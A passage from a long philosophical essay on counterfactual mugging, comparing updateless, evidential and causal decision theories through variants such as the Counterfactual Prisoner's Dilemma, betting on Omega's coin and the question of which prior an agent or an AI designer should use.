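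The case is harder if Omega changes what the simulation wants. Stastny imagines an agent that cares only about making paperclips, and an Omega that simulates a version of it that cares about staplers instead. The simulation runs the same decision procedure, so Omega still learns whether the agent would pay, but neither version cares about helping the other. Stastny thinks this mainly causes problems for CDT. If Omega runs the simulation only when the coin lands heads, it causes problems for EDT too. An agent that knows Omega changes the simulation's goal, and finds that it wants paperclips, can conclude that it is real and that the coin landed tails.

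### Whether this is still Nesov's problem

Nesov never said how Omega makes its predictions, so his description allows for simulation. A real person who received such a request would also have good reason to wonder what was going on, and a credence of about one in a hundred that she was in the right kind of simulation would be enough to make paying worthwhile.

Nesov asked whether to give up $100 for a benefit that is only counterfactual. Someone who pays because she may be Omega's simulation, or because she believes a world where the coin landed heads also exists, is trying to benefit a real person. Only someone who values what would have happened in a world that doesn't exist is paying for the benefit Nesov described, and her reason applies only to people who already have that unusual preference.

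The simulation argument also fails if the agent is sure she isn't a simulation. Suppose Omega adds that it predicts people from their letters and has never simulated anyone, and she believes it. Her credence that she is the simulation falls to zero, and paying is again worth −$100. An agent who pays because paying is part of the best policy would still hand over the money. DiGiovanni's refuser could pay when she thought she might be the simulation and keep her $100 once Omega had explained about the letters. She would be following the same principle both times, which is to do what her updated beliefs favor.

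## Whether those who refuse end up worse off

Both sides claim that their choice leaves people better off. Soares and Fallenstein said that agents who select policies outperform agents who first condition on what they see. By Schwarz's test, anyone who refuses Omega ends up $100 better off than anyone who pays. Both calculations are correct, since people who pay are richer on average, but among those Omega has just asked for money, the ones who refuse are richer.

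To show that refusing makes the late adopter worse off, a defender of paying needs to find something she herself loses by refusing, rather than something she would have missed out on if the coin had landed heads.

### Who gets the benefit

Abram Demski's *Two Types of Updatelessness* separates out the problems in which updateless reasoning benefits the very person who is choosing, and calls them "all-upside". His example is Agent Simulates Predictor, a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has enough computing power to work out what the predictor predicted. If she would use that knowledge to justify taking both boxes, the predictor expects this and leaves the opaque box empty. If she ignores it and takes only the opaque box, she gets the million herself.

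Demski calls counterfactual mugging "mixed-upside". The gain from paying goes to another possible self, one the person deciding "does not even believe in any more". Demski therefore considers it quite subjective to claim that paying has a higher expected value, because the claim depends entirely on one's prior.

One reader objected that the gain goes to a different possible self in both all-upside and mixed-upside cases. Someone who takes only the opaque box prevents the self who would have faced an empty one from existing, rather than making that self richer. The reply restated the distinction in terms of commitments. In an all-upside case, a commitment replaces some possible outcomes with definitely better ones. In a mixed-upside case, it makes some outcomes better and others worse, so whether it is worth making depends on how likely those outcomes are.

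A person can accept updateless reasoning in the first kind of case and reject it in the second. According to Demski, some decision theories can be constructed to do this, and he mentions one, asymptotic decision theory. He doubts that any natural theory would do the reverse. So a refuser could admit that updateful choice sometimes leaves people with less money than they could have had, and still deny that it leaves her worse off when Omega asks for $100.

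### When Omega asks on both sides

Chris Leong and a forum writer called cousin_it independently thought of a variant that seems to make this position uncomfortable. In the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma, Omega is a perfect predictor that asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands. It then gives you $10,000 if it predicted that you would have paid on the other side. There are four policies:

| Policy | Result on tails | Result on heads | Average |
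|---|---|---|---|
| Always pay | $9,900 | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| Pay only on tails | −$100 | $10,000 | $4,950 |
| Pay only on heads | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Always refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The second row is Nesov's original deal, and the third is the same deal with the sides of the coin swapped, so the variant combines two counterfactual muggings. It gets its name because your tails self and your heads self are placed like the two prisoners, in that each can give up $100 to bring the other $10,000, although only one of these selves ever exists.

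Whether the coin lands heads or tails, people who always pay end up with $9,900 and people who always refuse end up with nothing, so the probability anyone gives to either result doesn't matter. In a 2020 follow-up, *Applying the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma to Logical Uncertainty*, Leong therefore classes the case as all-upside.

Leong thinks the new case nevertheless supports paying in the original problem, because it undermines the best reason for refusing. The refuser says that she knows the coin landed tails, so what would have happened on heads is irrelevant. Leong states this as a general rule that you should consider only possibilities in which everything you know before deciding is true. Suppose you follow the rule in the new case and see tails. Omega has already made its prediction about heads, so paying seems only to cost you $100, and you refuse. On heads you would have refused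 for the same reason. You therefore get nothing, although you cared only about doing well in the actual world.

He concludes that we should evaluate policies rather than single acts, and do so from the point of view we had before the coin landed. The second step is needed because someone who picks a policy after seeing tails will want to pay only on heads, which would bring her $10,000. But after seeing heads she would have wanted the opposite policy. Omega foresees this, so she gets nothing. Leong thinks that once we choose policies from before the toss, the symmetry of the coin makes paying the natural choice in Nesov's problem too.

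Cousin_it could not think of a case where an agent who doesn't care about its counterfactual selves is certain to do better than one who does, and challenged others to find one. Such cases are hard to find because a policy that earned more whether the coin landed heads or tails would also have the higher average, so an updateless agent would already have chosen it. This holds as long as Omega rewards people only for what they would do, and not for how they reached the decision.

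That is an advantage of being updateless, but it doesn't make refusing Nesov's request a mistake. A payer who has seen tails gains $9,900 in the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma but loses $100 in the original problem. Leong accepts that paying in one case doesn't commit anyone to paying in the other, and claims only to have removed the strongest objection to paying.

He also argues against caring about the other outcome only when the situation resembles a prisoner's dilemma, which looks to him like an unprincipled exception. But Demski's distinction supplies a fairly natural principle, that one could depart from one's present beliefs only if doing so brings a better result however the coin landed. A person who followed this rule would pay if Omega asks whichever way the coin lands, and refuse if it asks only on tails.

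### Two choices that are nearly the same choice

A commenter on Leong's argument denied that the new case requires anyone to depart from their present beliefs. Your choice on tails is strong evidence of what you would have chosen on heads, because the two requests differ only in which side of the coin Omega names. The commenter compared the two requests to a Prisoner's Dilemma between two copies of one person, one in a room with green walls and the other in a room with blue walls. Nobody would expect the wall color to make one copy cooperate and the other betray.

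EDT can therefore recommend paying without giving any weight to a world where the coin landed heads. Let a be the probability that she would have paid on heads, given that she pays on tails, and let b be the same probability given that she refuses on tails. She now knows that the coin landed tails, and her two options are worth:

Pay: 10,000a − 100

Refuse: 10,000b

Paying is better whenever a − b is more than 0.01, so the evidence needs to shift her opinion of her heads self by only just over one percentage point. In Nesov's problem, no amount of evidence makes paying better, because nobody gets $10,000 on tails. A follower of EDT can pay in one case and refuse in the other for the same reason.

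A comment under *Applying the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma to Logical Uncertainty* contains the same objection. According to the comment, only someone who uses classical CDT is sure to end up with nothing, and a person might pay simply because paying is guaranteed to be better in the branch she is in, without needing to consider other branches.

Leong's first answer was to leave out what the agent knows about her own way of deciding. If she took into account that she always maximizes utility, only one act would usually be possible, leaving nothing to compare it with. So he imagined that her choices on tails and heads could vary independently. But he later accepted the objection. An agent may know that she will do the same thing on heads as on tails without yet knowing what it will be.

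Leong proposed to fix this by making the sums unequal. Suppose Omega asks for $100 on heads but $200 on tails. People who always pay now get $9,900 on heads and $9,800 on tails, and people who always refuse still get nothing. Even if you know that you would pay $100 on heads and that you decide consistently, you can no longer infer that you would pay $200 on tails. Leong suspected that you would then have to consider whole strategies.

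The repair weakens the connection between the two choices, but probably not by enough to make a follower of EDT refuse. If she has seen tails, she should now pay whenever a − b is more than 0.02. Suppose she thinks there is a 0.95 chance that she would have paid $100 on heads if she pays $200 now, and a 0.6 chance if she refuses. Paying is then worth $9,300 and refusing $6,000. She would refuse only if the sums or the circumstances differed so much that her choice on one side gave her practically no evidence about her choice on the other.

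If someone built such a case, EDT would recommend refusing on both sides, and its followers would always end up with nothing. That would be embarrassing for them, as the equal-sums case already is for followers of CDT. A defender of CDT will reply, as she does about Newcomb's problem, that the payers had $10,000 waiting for them and she did not.

Leong later wished he had used a version in which Omega asks for only $1 and does $1 million of damage to anyone it predicted would have refused if the coin had landed the other way. Refusers are then certain to lose a large sum, whereas in the original they only missed a prize. The objection still applies, because a follower of EDT will pay if doing so raises her estimate of the chance that her other self would pay by more than one in a million.

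The follow-up essay extends the argument to mathematical facts. Instead of a coin, Omega uses the parity of the 10,000th digit of π, which you can't work out. If the digit is even, there is no possible world in which it is odd, so it is hard to say what you would have done if it were odd. Leong answers that Omega only needs to predict how you would respond to being told that the digit was odd, which is clearly defined even if the statement is false. Always paying is again worth $9,900 for certain. Leong takes this as a reason to pay when Omega asks only on the losing side, but the step from one problem to the other is no easier to justify than it was with the coin.

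The Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma does show that paying after the toss can benefit a late adopter. If Omega asked on both sides, she could first hear of the deal after seeing tails, pay, and end up $9,900 richer, even if she had not become updateless sooner. But in her own problem, Omega pays her nothing after tails. The case is an argument against refusing in her problem only if her sole reason for refusing is a rule that would also make her refuse when Omega asks on both sides.

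### Betting on the coin beforehand

Cousin_it's other argument applies directly to Nesov's deal. Suppose a refuser and a payer can both bet on Omega's coin at even odds before meeting Omega. The refuser bets $X on heads. The payer bets $(X − 5,050) on heads or, if that number is negative, $(5,050 − X) on tails.

| | Tails | Heads |
|---|---|---|
| Refuser, from Omega | $0 | $0 |
| Refuser, from the bet | −$X | $X |
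| **Refuser's total** | **−$X** | **$X** |
| Payer, from Omega | −$100 | $10,000 |
| Payer, from the bet | $(5,050 − X) | $(X − 5,050) |
| **Payer's total** | **$(4,950 − X)** | **$(4,950 + X)** |

The payer finishes $4,950 ahead of the refuser whether the coin lands heads or tails. For example, if the refuser doesn't bet, the payer bets $5,050 on tails. If the coin lands tails, she wins $5,050 and gives Omega $100. If it lands heads, she loses $5,050 but receives $10,000 from Omega.

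The refuser can't do the same to her. Whatever the two of them bet, the payer's lead on tails and her lead on heads add up to $9,900, because changing the bets only moves money from one outcome to the other. So she must be ahead in at least one outcome.

This argument is stronger than an appeal to averages because the bet turns an average gain of $4,950 from paying into a guaranteed $4,950. The mixed-upside case becomes an all-upside one. That is awkward for anyone who follows updateless reasoning only in all-upside cases, since she has a reason to place the bet, pay Omega on tails and treat the two as a single decision.

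Leong replied that the bet comes too early, because in Nesov's problem you don't hear of the deal until the coin has landed. The payer in cousin_it's argument would have no reason to move her bet by $5,050 unless she already knew about Omega. If neither woman had heard of the deal when she bet, both might have put $20 on heads. On tails, the payer would then lose $120 and the refuser $20.

The odds matter as well. If a bookmaker sets odds that give heads a probability of q, the most that the payer can lock in on both outcomes is:

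10,100q − 100

This is the formula for the value of committing to pay, with the bookmaker's odds in place of her own credence in heads. Once everyone knows that the coin landed tails, she can lock in only a loss of $100. The late adopter might still find a bookmaker who hasn't heard the result and will give her even odds. But then she should bet as much as she can on tails, and she will win that bet whether or not she pays Omega, so she ends up with $100 more if she refuses.

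Even someone who did place the bet in time gains nothing on tails by paying. With $5,050 in winnings, she can hand over $100 and keep $4,950, or refuse and keep it all. The package was attractive because of the prospect of $10,000 on heads, which she could expect only if she was going to pay on tails. So the argument shows that someone who hears about the deal before the toss is certain to do better by becoming a person who pays. It counts against passing up an earlier chance to become updateless, which the late adopter never had, but not against refusing to pay after tails.

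This reflects a more general dispute about certain losses. In *Winning isn't enough* (2024), Jesse Clifton and Anthony DiGiovanni accept that it is bad to take a sequence of actions that you are certain is worse for you than some alternative. They add in a footnote that, on Hedden's view, a later self may have no duty to avoid a loss that was certain only from an earlier self's position. One can refuse Omega without accepting Hedden's view, since a late adopter who has placed no bet loses nothing by refusing.

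### Averages and the person being asked

The average result depends on whom we include. Suppose a thousand people play Nesov's game, and all of them would pay if they saw tails. About 500 see heads and collect $10,000 each, while the rest lose $100 each, so the group ends up about $4.95 million richer. If we instead include only people who have already seen tails, a thousand of them would lose $100,000 in total by paying and nothing by refusing.

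Philosophers have long argued about comparisons of this kind, usually over Newcomb's problem. *Riches and Rationality* (Gallow 2019) presents the argument as a conversation between two game show contestants. Erica takes one box, Chloe takes two, and Erica asks Chloe why she isn't rich. The predictor is right 90% of the time and the transparent box holds $10,000, so people who choose like Erica make $900,000 on average and people who choose like Chloe make $110,000. Chloe protests that Erica simply had more money in front of her.

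In an earlier round, the contestants chose between taking only the left-hand cup and taking both cups, and they could see inside. The right-hand cup always held $10. The left-hand one held $100 if the predictor expected the contestant to take only that cup, and nothing otherwise. A contestant called Fred found the $100, took it and left the $10 behind. He ended up richer than Erica, whose left-hand cup was empty, but Erica thinks he should have taken the $10 as well. She says it isn't fair to compare her with Fred because he had better options. For a fair comparison, two people must have the same options, the same evidence and the same values.

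By that standard, refusing Omega on tails does better than paying. The payer and the refuser both know that the coin landed tails, both can keep $100 or give it away, and neither can get anything more. Chloe would also require that both have the same money in front of them, which they do. So Erica and Chloe would agree about this case, though they disagree about Newcomb's problem. They would disagree about the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma, where people who pay on tails usually have $10,000 coming to them and people who refuse usually don't.

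When the coin lands heads, someone who would have paid on tails ends up much richer than a refuser, but she makes no choice in that case, because Omega gives her the money without asking her for anything. Her defenders can say that she earned it through her policy, and that we should be testing the policy.

Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, treats the question as one of experimental design. A pharmacist who wants to know whether a drug works varies the drug and controls for everything else. Someone testing choices can vary either the act or the whole decision theory that people use. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes does better if we vary the act and hold the contents of the boxes fixed, but taking one does better if we vary the theory, even when the boxes are transparent, because the predictor responds to the theory. Greene thinks this difference in what is varied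 explains the disagreement better than a dispute about how to define expected utility does.

In counterfactual mugging, if we compare people who differ only in what they do after tails, those who refuse finish $100 ahead. If we compare people who follow different decision theories, those who pay seem to finish $4,950 ahead on average, provided that the experiment starts before the toss. But Greene's method begins with a description of what the agent believes, including her probabilities, and then constructs a situation in which those beliefs are accurate. If we describe the late adopter as she is when Omega asks, she is certain that the coin landed tails, so it must land tails in every trial. The people who pay then finish $100 behind in both comparisons.

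*Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* makes a similar point about the version with a digit of π, calling it "a matter of perspective" whether paying counts as winning or losing. Stastny finds it natural to reason that we already know a world in which Omega hands over the prize is impossible, so we win by refusing. To count the prize, we would have to give that world some weight in our prior, and he thinks this needs its own justification.

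## Which earlier standpoint counts

Defenders of paying judge the late adopter's choice by the probabilities she had before the toss. But she had different beliefs at five, at fifteen and on the morning she met Omega, and some agents did not exist before the toss. To follow the policy an earlier self would have chosen, she needs to know which earlier self counts, and the answer can determine whether she pays.

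### Five candidates

The nearest earlier standpoint is her own, just before she met Omega. At that point she knew how coins behave and what $100 is worth, but not how this coin had landed.

Cohesive decision theory uses "initial credences" instead, and in a footnote Meacham gives three ways to understand them without choosing between them. They could be the first credences the agent ever had, or the credences she ought to have if she had no evidence, which he calls "ur-priors". They could also be the initial credences of an ideal subject in her situation, which would make his theory a kind of "ideal observer theory" of prudence.

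On the evidence-free reading, whether someone should pay depends on their credences in the absence of evidence, and Bayesians disagree about these. Objective Bayesians think everyone ought to have the same ones, while subjective Bayesians allow them to differ from person to person. If the subjective Bayesians are right, two people with the same evidence could face the same request, and one should pay while the other should refuse because their evidence-free credence in heads was below 1/101.

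If someone built the agent, the designer's beliefs are a fifth candidate.

These standpoints can disagree even about an ordinary person. Suppose she read in Saturday's newspaper that a certain coin had landed tails, then met Omega on Monday. The policy of paying was worth −$100 by what she believed on Sunday, but $4,950 by her first credences, which she had long before she saw the newspaper. This difference doesn't show up in Nesov's version because she learns of the deal and the result together. In *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT*, Stastny writes that what updatelessness means depends on "what you consider your ex-ante perspective to be", and he counts the choice of a prior among UDT's open problems.

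### An agent created after the flip

The candidate standpoints differ more sharply when the agent is created after the toss. Suppose the coin is tossed on Monday, and on Tuesday someone creates an agent and puts the result in its memory before switching it on. The maker would also have created the agent and told it the result if the coin had landed heads. The agent has never been unsure about the coin. Compare it with a person who was alive on Monday and knew nothing about the toss. The table assumes the evidential version of Meacham's rule, so that the time of Omega's prediction doesn't matter, and that anyone ignorant of the result gives heads a probability of 0.5.

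| Beliefs used to judge the policy | Person alive and ignorant before the flip | Agent created after the flip, knowing the result |
|---|---|---|
| Its own, just before it met Omega | Pays | Refuses |
| Its first credences | Pays | Refuses |
| Those it ought to have with no evidence | Pays | Pays |
| Those of an ideal reasoner in its place | Pays | Refuses if the ideal reasoner also starts out knowing the result; otherwise pays |
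| Its designer's | Has no designer | Pays if the designer did not yet know the result; otherwise refuses |

The created agent's first credence in heads is zero, so if it acts on its first credences, it should do the same thing as an updateful agent. Meacham's other formula is for people who are unsure what they used to believe. The created agent knows what it first believed, so that formula gives the same result.

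It is odd that these two should act differently, since they are equally certain of tails, hear the same words from Omega, and have the same two options. A refuser like Schwarz, who thinks that how a situation came about is generally irrelevant to what one should do in it, will say that neither should pay.

A defender of paying can treat them alike by using evidence-free credences for both, but nobody ever holds those credences. A person drawn to updateless reasoning because it respects what she would have chosen would now be following the choice of someone who never existed. This isn't a problem for Meacham, because his rule isn't based on loyalty to what one would have chosen. He would still have to say what someone without any evidence ought to believe about coins and Omega, and the answer matters a good deal.

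### What a designer would want

The forum writer cousin_it deals with such puzzles by asking "which decision theory we'd want to program into an AI". Someone designing an AI before the toss should make it pay. Chris Leong allowed that counterfactual mugging might have no bearing on building AI, but noted that somebody could set one up before an AI was built. The best design would then depend on what the designer knows. If the coin has landed and the designer hasn't looked, an AI that pays is worth $4,950 more than one that refuses, but if the designer has seen tails, it is worth $100 less.

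Abram Demski pointed out where this leads. An updateless agent refuses if its prior already contains the result, but only makers who knew the result, and who were not updateless about it themselves, would want to build such an agent. He then asked where those makers came from. Makers have makers too, and at some point in the sequence a more rational agent came from a less rational one. (If Omega uses a mathematical fact instead of a coin, the same question arises, and Demski thinks it sensible to refuse when the fact is the first digit of π.)

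Demski's *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* (2024) includes an imagined dialogue about which prior a designer should install in an AI. The speaker who defends standard UDT answers "exactly our own prior". With a broader prior, the AI would give up things we value to benefit worlds we don't believe in. With a prior that already includes too much information, it would turn down trades we would gladly make, as the agent in the table does if we go by its first credences.

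We don't know exactly what our own prior is. Suppose an AI's designers have narrowed theirs down to two possibilities, and an AI that hedged between them would cause a catastrophe by the standards of their actual prior. They would want the AI to work out which prior is theirs, if it could, and act on it. So even designers who want an updateless AI want it to update about which prior to use. Demski thinks people are in the same position, since they are still finding out which prior they endorse. The late adopter therefore has to decide, after the coin has landed, which prior she should use, and can't just look up the one from which paying is best.

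### Does having met Omega count?

No-mega, the rival predictor from the comments on *Counterfactual Mugging*, gives $10,000 to people who would have refused Omega. As noted earlier, paying is the better policy only if p, the probability of meeting No-mega rather than Omega, is below about 0.33. Only the relative probabilities of the two beings matter, so p is one half even if you give each of them one chance in a trillion.

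In 2020, a LessWrong reader used that value to argue that UDT doesn't recommend paying, since paying was worth $2,475 and refusing $5,000. The usual reply is that you have met Omega, not No-mega. The reader answered that by the time you know this, you also know that the coin fell tails. If you may use what you have learned, the reader argued, you should refuse because you lost the toss, and if you may not, you should refuse because you could have met No-mega instead.

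Nesov defended using the knowledge of Omega. He agreed that the agent is never in the state of knowing about the deal but not how the coin landed; we construct that state to do the calculation. Without some limit on which predictors to include, anyone could reverse the verdict in any thought experiment by inventing another predictor, such as a No-mega who pays $50,000 to people who *would* pay Omega. He expected the rewards from all these unspecified beings to roughly cancel out. But he wrote that there was "no reason" to set aside the coin rather than the whole encounter, since an agent following UDT tries to set aside everything it knows.

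That concession supports the stricter answer, that having met Omega doesn't count. Under Wei Dai's original rule, the heads outcome still counts after the coin lands tails, because it depends on Omega's prediction of the late adopter's answer. The world with No-mega depends on No-mega's prediction of the same answer, so it still counts after she has met Omega. To justify paying, she needs to argue that No-mega was less likely than Omega from the start.

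Another reader made that argument from simplicity. A description of No-mega has to include a description of Omega's deal, since No-mega rewards people for how they would respond to it. The Solomonoff prior halves a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit in the computer program needed to specify it. If No-mega needs one extra bit, p is 1/3 and refusing is still slightly better, at $3,333 compared with $3,300 for paying. With two extra bits, p falls to 0.2 and paying is better, at $3,960 compared with $2,000. The reader suggested about a hundred extra bits, which would make No-mega's probability negligible.

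This is a reasonable defense of paying, but it depends on which earlier standpoint we choose. A prior based on no evidence might well penalize complexity in this way, but a person's first credences don't have to, and neither do her beliefs on the morning she met Omega.

### A deal nobody foresaw

The late adopter had never heard of Omega, so her earlier beliefs may not have covered the deal. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant recommend UDT for the card game with Alice and Bob, but add that it "only makes sense if the earlier self can foresee all possible situations". An ideal reasoner whose prior contains every possibility can do that. But a real agent is smaller than its world and has to think of new possibilities as it goes along, so its earlier self doesn't know enough to make all its decisions.

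In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin propose a remedy that distinguishes being uncertain about a possibility from never having thought of it. When an "open-mindedly updateless" agent thinks of a new possibility, it replaces its old prior with the one it now thinks it should have had at an earlier moment, "time 0". It then follows the policy that is best under the revised prior. Ordinary updating instead shifts probability among possibilities the agent had already considered.

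Their example is a game of Chicken, in which two drivers race toward each other and each can swerve or keep going. Alice's opponent predicts her and acts first. A normal predictor swerves if it predicts that she would keep going whatever it did. But some predictors are crazy and never swerve, and Alice hasn't thought of these until she sees her opponent keep going. With the example's payoffs, she should now swerve if she thinks her revised prior should have given crazy predictors a probability above one in ten. A normal predictor that foresees this policy can exploit it by keeping going on purpose, so that she thinks of crazy predictors and swerves. Macé and colleagues accept this weakness because they consider it better than ignoring the new possibility.

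Their distinction seems to suit the late adopter well. Hearing about Omega gives her a new possibility to consider, while hearing that the coin fell tails is ordinary evidence. She could add the deal to her old prior, together with No-mega if someone mentions it, and leave the probability of tails at 0.5.

However, Macé and colleagues define time 0 as the epistemic perspective from which the agent decides to go updateless. The late adopter decides this after hearing about the deal and how the coin landed. Her prior at time 0 therefore gives heads no weight, so by their definition she should refuse. She could use their method with an earlier time 0, but she would need another reason to choose it. They also leave open how to set the revised prior, and so how much weight to give No-mega.

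### When the earlier self was wrong

Even an earlier self who had considered the deal might have had poor beliefs. Martín Soto argued in 2024 that an updateless agent may behave very foolishly because of false beliefs it held when it fixed its prior. He doubts that an agent ever knows enough to fix its prior for good, because there is always more to learn and the agent can't easily tell in advance what will be useful.

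Yudkowsky replied that updatelessness has never meant refusing to learn. On his account, an updateless agent takes in new information and responds as its past self would have wanted it to in that situation. It never needs to stay ignorant, unless someone sets out to punish it for knowing things. Soto agreed with this description but thought his problem remained, because the prior still determines the agent's policy for responding to what it learns, and agents with different priors will choose different policies.

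Yudkowsky's reply works for a past self who was merely uninformed, since she could plan to act on whatever she found out, but it works less well for one who was badly mistaken about what would reward her. Suppose that at five, the late adopter would have given a 40% chance to a hidden fairy who predicts people's answers to Omega and leaves $10,000 for those who would refuse, and a 60% chance to Omega's deal. By those credences, paying has an expected value of $2,970 and refusing has one of $4,000. She stopped believing in fairies long ago, but if the fairy did exist, it would reward the refusal she is now considering. If she followed those early credences without updating, she would keep the $100 to get the fairy's reward.

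*A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* makes the same point with Lizard World, where lizards reward anyone whose policy on Earth is updateful. If the reward is large enough, an agent that initially gave itself an even chance of ending up there will refuse to pay Omega on Earth, even though it knows it is on Earth. A commenter objected that ordinary agents have this trouble too, since one that believes God rewards people after death for avoiding apples will never eat an apple. The commenter thought good priors would solve both problems. Demski answered that the updateless agent is worse off, because an ordinary agent can lose its belief in such a God as evidence comes in, whereas for an updateless agent only the prior probability matters.

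A similar worry came up in the discussion of *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, where one reader asked whether you would want your ten-year-old self to be able to bind you forever. You know more now, and you may think that in changing since then you found out who you should be. That is a good reason not to let a child's beliefs about the world govern you, but it isn't clearly a reason to use your newest piece of evidence, how the coin landed.

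Demski considers a compromise in which the standpoint moves. Suppose Omega comes back every week, asks for another $100 because of the same toss, and would have paid $10,000 on heads for every week in which you would have paid on tails. With a fixed prior, UDT recommends paying forever. Demski suspects that many people who pay gladly at first will feel foolish by the hundredth week. Under his principle of "Eventual Learning", the agent judges policies by a prior that lags behind its evidence but eventually updates on every fact. Such an agent might pay for some weeks and then stop. Demski does not go so far as to endorse this as a requirement of rationality. Whether the late adopter pays would depend on the length of the lag, and with any substantial lag she would still pay, because she learned about the coin only a moment ago.

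Demski sketches another compromise, based on bargaining between the tails self and the heads self. Each starts with $500, Omega comes five times, and they choose the number of payments that maximizes the product of their final sums. Paying twice leaves $300 on tails and $20,500 on heads, a product of 6.15 million. Paying three times gives slightly less, 6.1 million, and paying all five times gives zero. Maximizing the ordinary average of the two sums would instead mean paying all five times. If Omega came only once, the two selves would still agree to pay. But Demski admits that in a single counterfactual mugging the heads self has nothing to offer in return, so it is hard to see why the tails self would bargain.

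### Raising the price

Readers of *Counterfactual Mugging* soon asked how much they would be willing to give up. In one version, Omega asks you to murder 15 people, but would have explained how to build a safe and friendly artificial intelligence if the coin had landed the other way. In another, it asks you to blow up the observable universe, but would have filled ten regions the size of ours with everything humanity could want. Before the toss, both are excellent deals if you simply add up the good and bad on each side.

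One reader objected that anyone who seems to hear Omega ask them to kill is more likely to have gone mad than to have met Omega. An updateless agent can accept this, because her earlier self, in choosing whether to adopt a policy of killing at Omega's request, should have counted all the situations in which she would only imagine the request, and would probably have rejected the policy. She might also have had a rule against murder that no prize could outweigh. But the reader then imagined a world where everyone knows that Omega exists and keeps its promises, felt much less uncomfortable about the choice there, and concluded that some of the discomfort had come from social constraints rather than purely ethical ones.

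In an exchange with Demski, a critic offered a version that involves neither murder nor insanity. The coin lands tails, and Omega asks for your hand. If it had landed heads, Omega would have saved your life, provided you were willing to give up the hand on tails. Most people would accept this deal before the toss, but after tails, giving up the hand does nothing to protect your life. Someone who pays $100 because that policy was best before the toss has the same reason to give up her hand. If she would refuse, she is probably willing to pay the $100 partly because it is a small loss.
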